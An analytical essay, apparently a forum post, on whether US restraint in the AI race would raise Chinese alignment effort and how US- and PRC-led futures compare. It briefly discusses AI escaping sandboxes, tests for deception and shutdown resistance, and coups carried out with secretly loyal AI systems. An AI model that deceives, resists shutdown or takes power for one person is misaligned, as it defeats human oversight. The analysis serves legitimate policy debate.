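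TC260 created an AI Safety Working Group in March 2026, partly to draft those standards. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. His deputies come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a government centre that evaluates information security, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). At the first meeting, Zhou called on the group to anticipate the risks of the most advanced AI and to explore whether countries could recognise one another's test results.

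TC260's priorities for the year, as Concordia AI lists them, were more ordinary: classifying AI applications by risk, assessing companies' security, regulating humanlike chatbots, making agents safe, building guardrails, and protecting data. Work on agents and guardrails could reduce the risk of loss of control, but TC260's 90-page report on agents deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also proposes limits on how much an agent can do alone and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI, the source for most of these details, has since joined the working group, so it knows the subject well but is no longer a complete outsider.

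CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry and one of the main government-backed testers of AI. In February 2026, it expanded its AI Safety Benchmark to cover deception, loss of control, models' self-awareness, and dangerous misuse. Companies register for the tests, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, and CAICT has usually published the results without naming the models. This weakens the benchmark's effect, because a company with a worrying model can stay away and one that does badly usually avoids public embarrassment.

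CAICT's testing has also lagged behind its plans. In 2025, it published results only on hallucination and the security of coding models, although its original plan was broader. Its first results of 2026 showed that agents running on phones and other devices rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. One would expect this if developers had concentrated on the kind of safety that regulators enforce. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and Concordia AI could not say when CAICT would test for the rest.

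CAICT may consider loss of control less urgent. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near future (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). That judgement came before the incidents of summer 2026. In September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape from sandboxes and attack real systems (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*).

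The China AI Safety and Development Association mainly brings together researchers and institutions. China presented it in February 2025 as its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Unlike the British institute, which is a single body with its own staff, the association is a network of existing organisations. In July 2025, the association hosted the first full session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about AI and weapons of mass destruction (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*).

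Triolo argues that China doesn't need a single institute, because it often governs important technologies through several overlapping bodies. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tests, while researchers at Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work out which risks matter. Zeng's group studies catastrophic and even existential risks. Triolo is more hopeful than Graylin, although both attended the same conference. They can both be right, since Triolo writes mostly about institutes and Graylin about companies and regulators. The companies matter more for an estimate of p(doom), because they are training the models.

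Binding rules come closer to affecting the companies, but they mostly address problems other than alignment. The regulation on AI companions limits services that form emotional relationships with users and bans virtual partners for minors. The ethics measures require companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees that review AI projects before they begin, with a second review by experts for some high-risk projects. In principle, a committee could block a dangerous training run. But a company may appoint its own committee or pay an outside centre to do the review, and standards for what reviewers should look for have not yet been issued (Concordia AI). A revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*).

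The May 2026 guidelines on agents are more relevant because they name "operational loss of control" as a risk and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The duties that The Standard describes include no threshold that a model must meet, so a company could claim to comply after a small improvement.

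Legal scholars have proposed going further. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants a law requiring developers to monitor and assess the risk of a catastrophe caused by loss of control, and would extend this duty to agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law want accountability for extreme risks. A group at Nanjing University favours a short basic law that leaves the details to later rules. None of these drafts is official. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a comprehensive AI law for now, partly because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

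A mandatory national safety standard for agents may arrive sooner. China has begun drafting one, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Because Chinese companies treat safety as compliance, such a standard could affect their behavior much more than another voluntary framework. It would lower p(doom) more if developers had to test for deception and resistance to shutdown than if they had to test only for leaks and malicious plug-ins.

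## How much the PRC would invest in alignment without a race

The case for restraint depends most on the claim that, without American pressure, the PRC would be less reckless and would put more time and effort into alignment than it would in a race. In his model, niplav assumes this would lower p(doom) from 20% to 15%. With his other inputs unchanged, p(doom) would have to fall to about 11% before restraint became the better policy.

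Nobody has direct evidence of how much the PRC would invest in alignment without a race, because China has never developed advanced AI without an American competitor. Neither the carelessness of Chinese laboratories today nor growing Chinese interest in safety shows whether the PRC would invest more outside a race, since both exist alongside American competition. Evidence that Chinese effort on alignment changes when competitive pressure changes would be more useful.

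How much the PRC would invest in alignment also depends on what the United States does instead of racing. niplav imagined that the United States would continue its alignment research and share the results, while trying to get other countries not to build TAI, possibly by force. The shared research would help the PRC, but threats would put it under a new kind of pressure, and it might hurry to build TAI if it feared an attack on its data centres.

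### What Beijing has done when it felt secure

A 2025 history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment comes closest to testing how the PRC would act without a race. It describes a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen the rules when they think the country is behind in technology and tighten them when they think it is strong.

Between 2020 and late 2022, many in the Communist Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, or even passed it. The authorities stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in America. They also wrecked the private tutoring industry, which was worth tens of billions of dollars. Then ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed that developers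 guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which was practically impossible. Scholars objected, Baidu and other companies lobbied, and the final rules in July were milder. Officials also postponed a national AI law.

This supports niplav's claim, since it shows that the Chinese state can impose very costly limits on its technology companies and that it relaxed its rules when it felt behind. But the controls of 2020–22 had little to do with alignment. They required recommendation algorithms to promote "positive energy" and companies to label deepfakes. If Beijing felt secure again, it might tighten its control over what chatbots say about Taiwan rather than work on alignment.

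Few governments anywhere were regulating AI for loss of control in 2020, which weakens the precedent. When DeepSeek's success restored Chinese confidence in early 2025, China's response was more mixed. It introduced new rules on labelling AI-generated content, but 16 companies also made safety commitments much like those international companies had made in Seoul, and China launched its AI safety association.

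The economy makes the history harder to interpret. Growth was 8.4% in 2021, during the crackdown, and 3.1% in 2022, just before the rules loosened. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Beijing may have relaxed its rules mainly to create jobs. If so, an American withdrawal from the race would not make it tighten them again. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese AI has been strong since 2025 while the economy has been weak, and it does not predict which will influence policy more.

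### Whether the PRC would take more time

niplav expects the PRC to take four years longer without a race. If TAI would otherwise be 12 years away, four more years give the same number of researchers a third more time. If it would be only four years away, they get twice as long.

Part of the delay would happen even if Beijing didn't want it, because Chinese laboratories would have less American work to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. On that estimate, having less to follow would account for about seven months of niplav's four-year delay, and the remaining three-plus years would have to come from a Chinese decision to go more slowly.

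Recent Chinese statements don't suggest much interest in such a decision. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) quotes Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI strategy, at a panel debate in Hong Kong that December. Gao said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hold AI back because of "one concern or another". He wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy instead.

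Gao was answering American companies that are still ahead, and he might answer differently if they had stopped. But Beijing might not believe that they had. In September, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as a way to keep control of the market, and noted that the same companies were still buying computing power and releasing models. That objection would no longer apply if American data centres did stop training stronger models, but the companies would still own the chips and the finished models and could resume within weeks. If the PRC expected them to resume, it would have a reason to use the time to get ahead, and it would invest little more in alignment until it was confident that the Americans would not return to the race.

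Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told The News International (*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. If he is right, the PRC would still want advanced AI without a race, but it wouldn't necessarily hurry to build it.

### Whether Chinese leaders understand the danger

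niplav also thinks that leaders with technical training would be better at telling real solutions from false ones. Xi Jinping studied chemical engineering. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, offers some first-hand support. In October 2025 he told the comedian Jon Stewart that he had recently met a member of the Politburo, the group of 24 men who, in his words, control China. The man was an engineer who had done postdoctoral research at Imperial College London. According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, Hinton said that he "really understood" the idea that AI could become more intelligent than people and take over. Hinton left China more optimistic about that risk, though he did not say the same about criminals or terrorists misusing AI. He thought Chinese leaders understood the danger in a way that American politicians did not.

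This is one conversation with one of 24 people, and officials who meet a famous scientist worried about AI takeover have a strong reason to show they share his concern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hinton had an 80% chance of hearing this if the leadership was serious about the risk and a 40% chance if it wasn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 30% chance that the leadership was serious should raise that to 46%. The following summer, Xi himself referred to loss of control, which is better evidence because he did so in public, to his own officials as well as to foreigners.

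Even if Chinese officials understood the risk of misalignment, they might spend any extra time they had for AI's dangers on unemployment instead. Matt Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a survey of about a dozen Chinese people who help shape AI regulation and company policy. In 2024, they ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth out of seven concerns. In 2026, they put it almost level with misinformation at the top, far ahead of everything else. Sheehan calls the survey very unscientific, but says its result on jobs matches what he sees across Chinese AI policy.

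Technical expertise helps a government recognise a bad safety plan, but it doesn't make the government willing to delay development until it has a good one. Gao Wen has plenty of technical training and still puts development first. Many people at American laboratories understand alignment as well as anyone, and those laboratories have been racing for years.

A determined leadership could order a laboratory to stop a training run and send inspectors to check, but it couldn't ensure that researchers would find out how to align a system more capable than themselves. Central power is therefore evidence that the PRC could take more time, but weaker evidence that it would use the time well.

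### Whether chip limits hold back safety work

Several people Graylin met in Shanghai blamed some of the neglect on American export controls, which leave Chinese labs less computing power for safety testing. They argued that the United States would let China have more chips if it really cared about safety. If this is right, restraint that included lifting the controls would also increase Chinese work on alignment.

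The argument is plausible up to a point. Testing an AI agent on long tasks takes a lot of computing power, and Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese engineers lose time adapting their models to domestic chips. But a laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for safety. Suppose it has 100 units and uses 2 for safety, then gets twice as many chips. If the share stays the same, safety work goes from 2 units to 4 and everything else from 98 to 196. The laboratory does more testing, but it also builds a more dangerous system sooner.

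More chips would clearly help only if Chinese developers used a larger share of their computing power for safety, and there is little sign that they would. According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which cites Nikkei Asia, Chinese developers released 16 models in one month despite the chip limits. Some of these models were probably small, but the companies still had enough computing power to choose between another launch and more testing.

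The claim is more convincing for universities and institutes. Triolo points out that proper evaluation requires access to training systems, saved versions of a model from different stages of training, and data on what happens inside it. Researchers who already want to study misalignment would use extra computing power to do so. The United States could offer them time on computers outside China without sending chips to Moonshot or DeepSeek.

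Triolo expects Chinese developers to have more domestic computing clusters by the end of 2026 and better access to Nvidia chips abroad. If safety work doesn't grow along with that supply, the shortage of computing power was not the main obstacle. If Chinese companies slowed down because the race was over, they could also free computing power for safety by training fewer models, even without new chips.

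### Competition inside China

American restraint would not stop Chinese companies from competing with one another. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led the month of 16 releases. NDTV Profit, citing Bloomberg, reports that Moonshot has raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and that DeepSeek is close to raising $12 billion. Investors who pay such prices expect growth. Hinton called the Chinese start-ups very aggressive and said the government lets winners emerge from competition instead of choosing them.

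An American halt might make this rivalry worse. According to Graylin, Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, so Chinese labs depend increasingly on foreign sales. If American companies stopped improving their models, the Chinese labs would compete for the American companies' customers around the world. Local officials would encourage this competition because their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax-base growth, innovation and social stability.

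Other factors could reduce the pressure on Chinese developers to rush. The Shanghai exhibition had more than 100 AI models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026, so weaker competitors are already dropping out. The state also owns part of DeepSeek and could merge the remaining developers or license only a few of them, which would remove much of the pressure.

Beijing's main reason to take control of developers is national security, and that reason would weaken if the United States left the race. The Carnegie Endowment reports that provincial officials screen DeepSeek's potential investors and that some of its staff have handed in their passports, and it links such measures to the government's growing view of AI as a security matter. Without a race, the PRC might therefore either still feel threatened and centralise development, or relax and have many competing companies. Anyone who assumes both relaxation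 and central control should explain why they would occur together.

Chinese laboratories treat safety as compliance, so most of the extra effort would have to come from new rules, which makes the outcome unusually dependent on a few officials. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks that Beijing's dismissive response to Amodei hides how much regulation it is planning. In *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, published by Trivium, she argues that China takes the risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. A government with that view could require many more safety tests without delaying AI development.

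### Who would do the research

Far fewer people work on misalignment in China than in the United States. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Oscar Delaney (posting as OscarD, 2025) attributes part of this gap to the West's general lead in AI research rather than to a deep cultural difference. If he is right, the number in China should grow as Chinese AI advances. Four extra years would be enough to train a cohort of doctoral students, but not many experienced research leaders.

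Chinese laboratories can also use the alignment research that American ones publish, and some may have copied more directly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A company that trains on such exchanges may copy some of Claude's good behaviour along with its abilities, but it doesn't learn how Anthropic checks whether that behaviour is genuine.

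If American laboratories closed, much of this supply would end. If they stopped only their work on capabilities, many of their researchers could move to alignment, and China might have more research to borrow than before. But those researchers would be studying American models that fell further behind the PRC's, so their results would help only if they also applied to the stronger Chinese models and Chinese developers trusted them. Hinton thinks rival states will share methods for preventing an AI takeover because none of them wants one to happen anywhere.

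### A Chinese lead and a PRC left alone

Delaney concludes that a Chinese lead would significantly reduce the chances of solving alignment. He expects the leading project would put less effort into alignment, because fewer people in China deeply understand the risk. He also argues that since the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both states racing recklessly. An American lead could be long enough to allow a pause, though he isn't sure the Americans would pause. A Chinese lead might help in one way, because the state would probably have brought its developers under central control by then, so they might compete less with each other, but he considers this effect weak.

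Greenblatt's estimate of what it would take to avoid a takeover came from an online discussion. The person who started it thought that a government might eventually have to shut down a popular and profitable AI project, and doubted that Washington would do it. Others replied that American laboratories were more likely to invest in safety, that people worried about AI had more influence over them, and that Chinese censorship could hide accidents and silence whistleblowers. One participant attributed roughly two fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher risk of misaligned takeover and the rest to a worse future if no takeover occurred. But the same participant warned that a Chinese win is more likely when the race is close, and that close races are dangerous in themselves.

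The average risk across worlds where the PRC leads can differ from the risk the PRC would pose if the United States chose to stop. Suppose there are ten possible worlds in which the PRC is ahead. Nine are close races with a p(doom) of 20%, and in the tenth the PRC has no serious competitor and p(doom) is 12%. The average is about 19%. Using that average to judge American restraint would overstate the risk by about seven points, because restraint would put the PRC in a situation more like the tenth world.

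The table sorts the arguments according to whether they still apply.

| Why a Chinese win might raise takeover risk | If the United States had chosen to stop |
|---|---|
| A Chinese lead would be narrow, so both states would rush | Mostly disappears, unless the PRC expects the Americans to resume |
| Few Chinese researchers work on misalignment | Applies at first, and less if the PRC takes several more years |
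| Chinese companies spend less on safety than American ones | Applies in part, since competition with each other would continue |
| Censorship could hide accidents and silence critics | Applies in full |
| Advocates of safety have little influence over Chinese laboratories | Applies in full, and those laboratories would be the only ones still building |

Delaney's argument about narrow leads is therefore only a reason to avoid a close race, but his argument about the shortage of people who understand the risk does count against unilateral restraint.

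Even if the PRC would be much safer without a race than with one, it could still be more dangerous than the United States in a race. niplav's own figures of 15% and 10% fit this pattern.

### Three cases for extra effort

The following figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They convert extra effort into a p(doom) in four steps.

1. Score the alignment research that the PRC could draw on in a race as 100, half of it Chinese and half borrowed. Assume that TAI would then be 12 years away, close to niplav's median date for the PRC.
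2. Multiply the Chinese half by the change in yearly effort and by the change in the number of years.
3. Add the borrowed research that remains.
4. Start from niplav's 20% and reduce p(doom) by a fixed proportion for every doubling of the total. If the total falls, raise p(doom) at the same rate.

The least certain number is the proportion in the last step, by which each doubling of research cuts the risk. Greenblatt's plans give a rough idea of it. On his newer figures, the risk falls from 45% under Plan D to 19% under Plan A, but he doesn't say how much more research Plan A would involve. If it involved 16 times as much (four doublings), each doubling would cut the risk by about 20%. If it involved 256 times as much (eight doublings), each would cut it by about 10%.

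| Case | Yearly Chinese effort | Extra years | Borrowed research | Total | p(doom) at 20% per doubling | p(doom) at 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unchanged | 1 | Halved | 79 | 22% | 21% |
| Middle | 3 times | 4 | Unchanged | 250 | 15% | 17% |
| High | 10 times | 6 | Unchanged | 800 | 10% | 15% |

In the middle case, for example, the Chinese half becomes 50 × 3 × 16/12 = 200. Adding the borrowed 50 gives 250, which is 1.32 doublings, and 20% × 0.8^1.32 is about 15%.

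In the low case, Beijing uses its freedom from race pressure to regulate content and protect jobs, Chinese companies keep competing, and American laboratories publish much less. The PRC makes no more effort on alignment than it would in a race and has less American research to borrow, so American restraint slightly raises the PRC's p(doom). The middle case would probably require Beijing to make developers test for deception and resistance to shutdown, and the United States to keep publishing. It gives niplav's 15% if each doubling of effort cuts the risk by 20%. Only effort beyond what the PRC would make in a race counts toward a tripling. Chinese safety papers have multiplied quickly since 2023, but that growth happened during the competition and would presumably continue in a race, so it doesn't count.

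The result also depends on how much of the research China borrows. If it borrowed four fifths of the total, then at 20% per doubling the middle case would lower p(doom) only to 17%, and the low case would raise it to 23%.

To lower the risk to the 11% that niplav's model requires, the PRC would need to do about six times as much alignment research as in a race if each doubling cut the risk by 20%, and about 46 times as much if each doubling cut it by 10%. Only the high case reaches 11%, and only if each doubling cuts the risk by 20%. Present evidence suggests that investment would fall between the low and middle cases. The Chinese state has the power to demand more, and its leaders increasingly mention the danger, but its rules and the companies' incentives mostly direct effort elsewhere.

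A serious accident could change that quickly. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident might reverse Beijing's policy on releasing open-weight models, and a frightened enough leadership might restrict training as well. But judging by how China handled Covid, she also thinks it would close itself off instead of explaining what had happened. The PRC might then become much more careful while foreign researchers, including those whose work it borrowed, did not learn what had gone wrong.

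## How good a future led by each state would be

If developers solve alignment, TAI will do what the people in charge of it want. The estimated effect of a race then depends on how good a future led by the United States, the PRC or both would be. There is little evidence about this, but it can affect the estimate more than p(doom) does.

Suppose the United States is certain to win a race and the PRC is certain to arrive first without one. Holding back is then the better policy only if

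```
V(PRC-led)     1 - p(doom in a race)
----------  >  ------------------------
V(US-led)      1 - p(doom without one)
```

If a US-led future is worth 100, a PRC-led one is worth 50, and p(doom) in a race is 40%, racing has an expected value of 60. Holding back is worth at most 50, even if an unhurried PRC removed every risk. If the two futures are worth the same, a difference of one percentage point in p(doom) is enough to determine which option is better. Halving both of niplav's values for a PRC-led future would raise the advantage of racing from 0.03 to 0.24.

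The gap in value between a US-led and a PRC-led future depends partly on what "led" means. A PRC with the first TAI might rule the world, or it might make its own government impossible to overthrow and leave other countries alone. Suppose a US-led future is worth 100, a world under Chinese rule 50, and a world in which the PRC is only the strongest state 95. If there is a 40% chance that the PRC would rule the world and a 60% chance that it would only be the strongest state, a PRC-led future has an expected value of 77.

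History is little help in estimating that probability. niplav notes that Ming China abruptly stopped its great naval voyages, for reasons that are still unclear, but also that China conquered Taiwan in the 17th century and Tibet in the 20th. In an online discussion that DMMF started, one participant saw no sign in China of the general expansionism that Japan showed in the 1930s. Another, who had spent almost a decade in China, replied that China was as imperialistic as other powers, only less successful. Past restraint is also weak evidence of what a state would do with far more power than anyone has ever had.

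### Ordinary life

Delaney, who is not American but has many American friends, wondered whether he preferred an American win for selfish reasons. He judges a future mainly by the welfare of everyone in it, and begins with three common objections to Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rule.

The first is the persecution of minorities such as Tibetans and Uyghurs. He calls it deeply tragic but expects it to affect a tiny share of the trillions of people who might eventually live. Most of those future people would be culturally Han Chinese, because the state would have assimilated the minorities, perhaps brutally, or left them out of space settlement.

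The second is repression. Rulers police speech because they fear losing power, and a government with superintelligence might have nothing to fear. If small drones could stop any violent revolt, the government might let people complain. Delaney is far from confident about this, since authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed repression even when secure, and free speech that can't change anything may not be worth much.

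The third is that planned economies innovate slowly. But superintelligence might process information well enough for central planning to compete with markets, or at least to avoid another Great Leap Forward. He concludes that the average person's welfare under the CCP might be fairly high.

Present-day figures fit this conclusion. A reader of his essay looked up how people rate their own lives in the World Happiness Report, where mainland China scored 5.9, compared with 6.7 in Taiwan, 6.0 in South Korea and 5.6 in Indonesia. The gap with Taiwan suggests that China's form of government makes people less satisfied with their lives, although Taiwan is also richer.

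niplav reasons in a similar way. Most people in China work, shop and look after their families much as people do elsewhere, and the country's growth since 1975 may have lifted more people out of poverty than any other episode in history. He says he wouldn't give up 10% of his lifespan to avoid living under a government like the PRC's. That implies that he values a year of such a life at more than 90% of a year of his own, which is higher than the 0.80 to 0.85 he assigns to a PRC-led future.

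niplav also argues that Xi Jinping seems less callous than history's worst dictators, and that the PRC hasn't started wars or killed large parts of its population. The claim about the PRC is false. It invaded Vietnam in 1979, and Mao's Great Leap Forward led to one of the deadliest famines ever, as *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out. niplav does name one "glaring exception", what he calls the genocide of the Uyghurs, but leaves measuring how bad it is for another time.

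Whether ordinary people would share in the wealth from TAI is a separate question. One reader told Delaney that a nominally communist party might spread it more equally than American company owners would. Another thought that almost any ruler would give away a small fraction of it. If the world economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times what the world produces now. Delaney was less sure, because a state that no longer needs its people's work has less reason to look after them unless they can vote. He would be more surprised to see the United States abandon its people than to see the PRC do so.

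### Whether most of the value lies elsewhere

A comfortable life for everyone may be only a small part of what is possible. Delaney thinks the best futures would look very different from today and that people would reach them only if they keep improving their moral views. In recent centuries, societies have given more weight to the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals. He believes most of these changes began in the West. The next ones might concern digital minds, which could greatly outnumber people. A society that ignored their welfare could make an enormous mistake without noticing.

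Delaney expects a few CCP leaders to keep nearly all the power, and he thinks liberal democracies take strange new ideas more seriously. If there is a moral truth, he expects it to resemble no current ideology, so a society that lets people argue is more likely to find it. If there isn't, he still expects open debate to produce a future that more people would endorse. He doesn't blame Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of it and is far more pluralistic.

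An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an excellent future is worth 100 and a merely comfortable one 10. If a US-led world has a 30% chance of becoming excellent and a PRC-led world 15%, their expected values are 37 and 23.5, so the PRC-led future is worth 64% of the US-led one. If the chances are 5% and 2%, the values are 14.5 and 11.8, and the PRC-led future is worth 81%. Delaney's conclusion therefore depends on both a Western advantage in moral progress and a good chance that the United States would use it.

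niplav doubts that it would. He agrees that most of the value lies in settling the universe after a long period of reflection, but he expects nearly all governments to do this badly. He asks whether vast computers descended from the PRC would differ much from those descended from the United States, and quotes a remark that nobody walking around Europe today would notice if Carthage had beaten Rome. He would change his mind if liberalism turned out to be unusually good at philosophy, which he thinks unlikely. The Carthage comparison is weak, because Rome couldn't stop later generations from changing course, and a government with superintelligence might be able to.

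Readers also challenged the claim about Western moral leadership. One pointed to Mohism, an ancient Chinese school that judged actions by their benefit to everyone, much as utilitarians do. Another asked for evidence that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, and Delaney admitted his claim was "more vibes-based". A third objected that Chinese leaders have changed their worldview several times in the past century and could do so again. Delaney replied that superintelligence could let rulers fix their values permanently. He remains fairly confident that a US-led future would be better by his own values, but quite uncertain how much better.

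### Belief in eternal punishment

Moral traditions can also make the future worse. In reply to Delaney, the cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out that the West has more utilitarians but also many more people who believe that some behaviour, or even some thoughts, deserve eternal punishment. He fears that these people might one day have the technology to act on that belief. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 6,485 American adults, 62% said they believed in hell.

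He also doubted that Western government would survive the arrival of AGI. Groups within the West might break away into AI-run communities or space colonies, each with vast computing power and its own rules. Despite his family's past with the CCP, he said he might slightly prefer a CCP-dominated future, though he considered both futures extremely risky.

David Althaus, a co-author of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, answered in February 2026 with a survey that suggested the opposite. He and his colleagues questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who met their standards for careful answers. They counted a respondent as endorsing eternal punishment only if the respondent agreed with a statement such as those below, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this.

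| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people suffer forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Althaus put the share of people who wish to punish at about 16–19% in China and 10–14% in the United States. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, so this wish doesn't seem to require a religion that teaches hell.

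Wei Dai was sceptical because he had found a table that seemed to show a quarter of Chinese respondents condemning at least 58% of humanity. Althaus explained that this table included people who had failed the attention checks. Among Chinese respondents who passed, a quarter condemned at least 10%. Wei Dai replied that if so many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, some careless answers had probably passed the checks.

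His co-author Clare Harris, who analysed the data, responded that few people clicking at random would pass all three tests, and that the share who passed changed little when she included everybody. A random clicker would pass only about 4% of the time, because "Forever" was one of 11 options and three of the seven points on the agreement scale counted as agreement, so random answers would pull the Chinese figure down. But somebody who always chose the last option would pass, and the survey didn't record response times, which could help identify such people. The samples also weren't representative, and translation may have changed what the questions meant.

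The survey greatly weakens Wei Dai's argument for preferring China, but it is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion because it covers the public, and the views of a few leaders would matter far more in a PRC-led future. The essay describes the CCP as pragmatic and authoritarian, without the religious fanaticism that is its main concern. A reply in the essay's discussion adds that rulers who only want power would have no reason to inflict endless suffering and would be more open to compromise than fanatics.

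Even a small chance of a future of mass torture could decide the comparison. Suppose a US-led future is worth 100 and a PRC-led one 80, but either could turn into a future of mass torture worth −2,000. If the chance of this is 2% under the United States and 1% under the PRC, their expected values fall to 58 and 59. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a percentage point, or say which state's is higher.

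### Who would hold the power

Democracy is a reason to prefer a US-led future only if the United States remains democratic. niplav sees a 35% chance that the people who control transformative AI in the United States would ignore the population and take all power for themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how this could happen.

Even a dictator now needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. A leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only that leader. A company head could have AI systems train later AI systems to be secretly loyal to him or her, until such systems were running the army's robots. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or find loopholes in the constitution.

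These methods would work in a democracy or an autocracy. Xi also depends on other people to rule, and the party can replace him or change course, but AI could make one man's rule permanent. The United States has more to lose because its power is less concentrated, but its courts, legislature and rival companies could prevent a coup. Forethought recommends auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers and letting no single person command enough of it to seize power. The PRC's institutions are less able to impose such limits on its leaders.

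Delaney similarly says that a risk of losing democracy is better than not having it. How much better depends on how bad a seizure of power would be. If 65% of US-led futures are worth 1 and the 35% with a seizure of power are worth 0.80, the same as niplav's PRC-led future after a race, the average is 0.93, close to niplav's 0.95. If a seizure leaves a future worth 0.50, the average is 0.83, which is below the 0.88 at which racing and holding back break even in niplav's model.

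Racing could itself make a seizure of power more likely. Forethought's report *AI-enabled coups* warns that military competition could push a government to deploy AI soldiers before settling whether they should obey the law or the president. It also considers the risk of a coup significantly higher when one project is far ahead, so the long American lead that Aschenbrenner wants would reduce the pressure to rush alignment work but make a coup easier. One of the report's authors suggests in a post about it that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI.

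### The case that a PRC-led future would be far worse

Delaney and niplav both treat the persecution of the Uyghurs as a small harm compared with the whole future. But it is also evidence of how the CCP treats people who differ from the majority and cannot resist. If the PRC led the world, most of humanity would be in that position, and digital minds might be too. A government that detains a minority for its religion and culture may not treat digital minds kindly if it doesn't recognise them as persons.

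Censorship also makes it harder to correct the CCP's mistakes. In the discussion DMMF started, a critic asked where people in China could publicly demand that the state stop collecting Uyghurs' biometric data. A participant who had taught at a Chinese university said students there spoke more freely than Westerners assume, but listed the CCP, Xi, the Uyghurs, Tibet and Taiwan as forbidden topics. Rulers most need correction on those topics. If AI checked every citizen for dissent, as Aschenbrenner fears, even fewer people would dare to raise them.

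Aschenbrenner's fear that such rule would never end has some support in history. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that internal protest hasn't overthrown the most totalitarian governments. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Life extension could keep a future ruler alive, and if the PRC dominated the world, there would be no foreign army left to intervene. The essay attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian governments, 30% to authoritarian ones, and less than 3% to democracies. It adds that an authoritarian government can become totalitarian fairly easily, because it only has to strengthen its existing controls.

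These are good reasons to put the PRC's value well below niplav's figures, but they don't show that the present CCP would behave like Mao's. Counting deaths only against the government that did the killing can also understate the responsibility of democracies. A commenter on the essay cites the murder of 500,000 to one million people in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. An American leader who seized power with AI could be just as hard to remove as a Chinese one, but the PRC is more likely to end up with such a leader because it is already much closer to that kind of rule.

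### A shared future

niplav gives a future led by MAGIC a value of 1 by definition, so his model offers no evidence that sharing is better. The best argument for it is that two states that can inspect and block each other make it harder for one person to take everything. Including more people in decisions about the future also brings in more moral views, so they are less likely to make one group's mistakes permanent.

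A joint project would still concentrate development in one place, which Forethought advises governments to avoid unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If the two states shared power by dividing the world or the reachable universe, each could do as it liked in its own part. Suppose a future led by one state would be worth 100 and a future led by the other 70. An equal division would be worth 85 to someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources. It could be worth nearly 100 to someone who mainly wants everyone alive today to live well, because half the resources would be ample and each side might let people leave.

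### How the answer depends on ethics

Delaney says that his welfare-based approach is relatively favorable to the CCP, and that anyone who values diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake should rate a CCP-led future considerably lower. The figures below show how much reasonable people could disagree. They are for a case in which the United States would certainly win a race, the PRC would certainly reach transformative AI first without one, and the PRC would then have a p(doom) of 15%.

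| What the estimator values most | Value of a PRC-led future, if a US-led one is worth 100 | Racing is better if its p(doom) is below |
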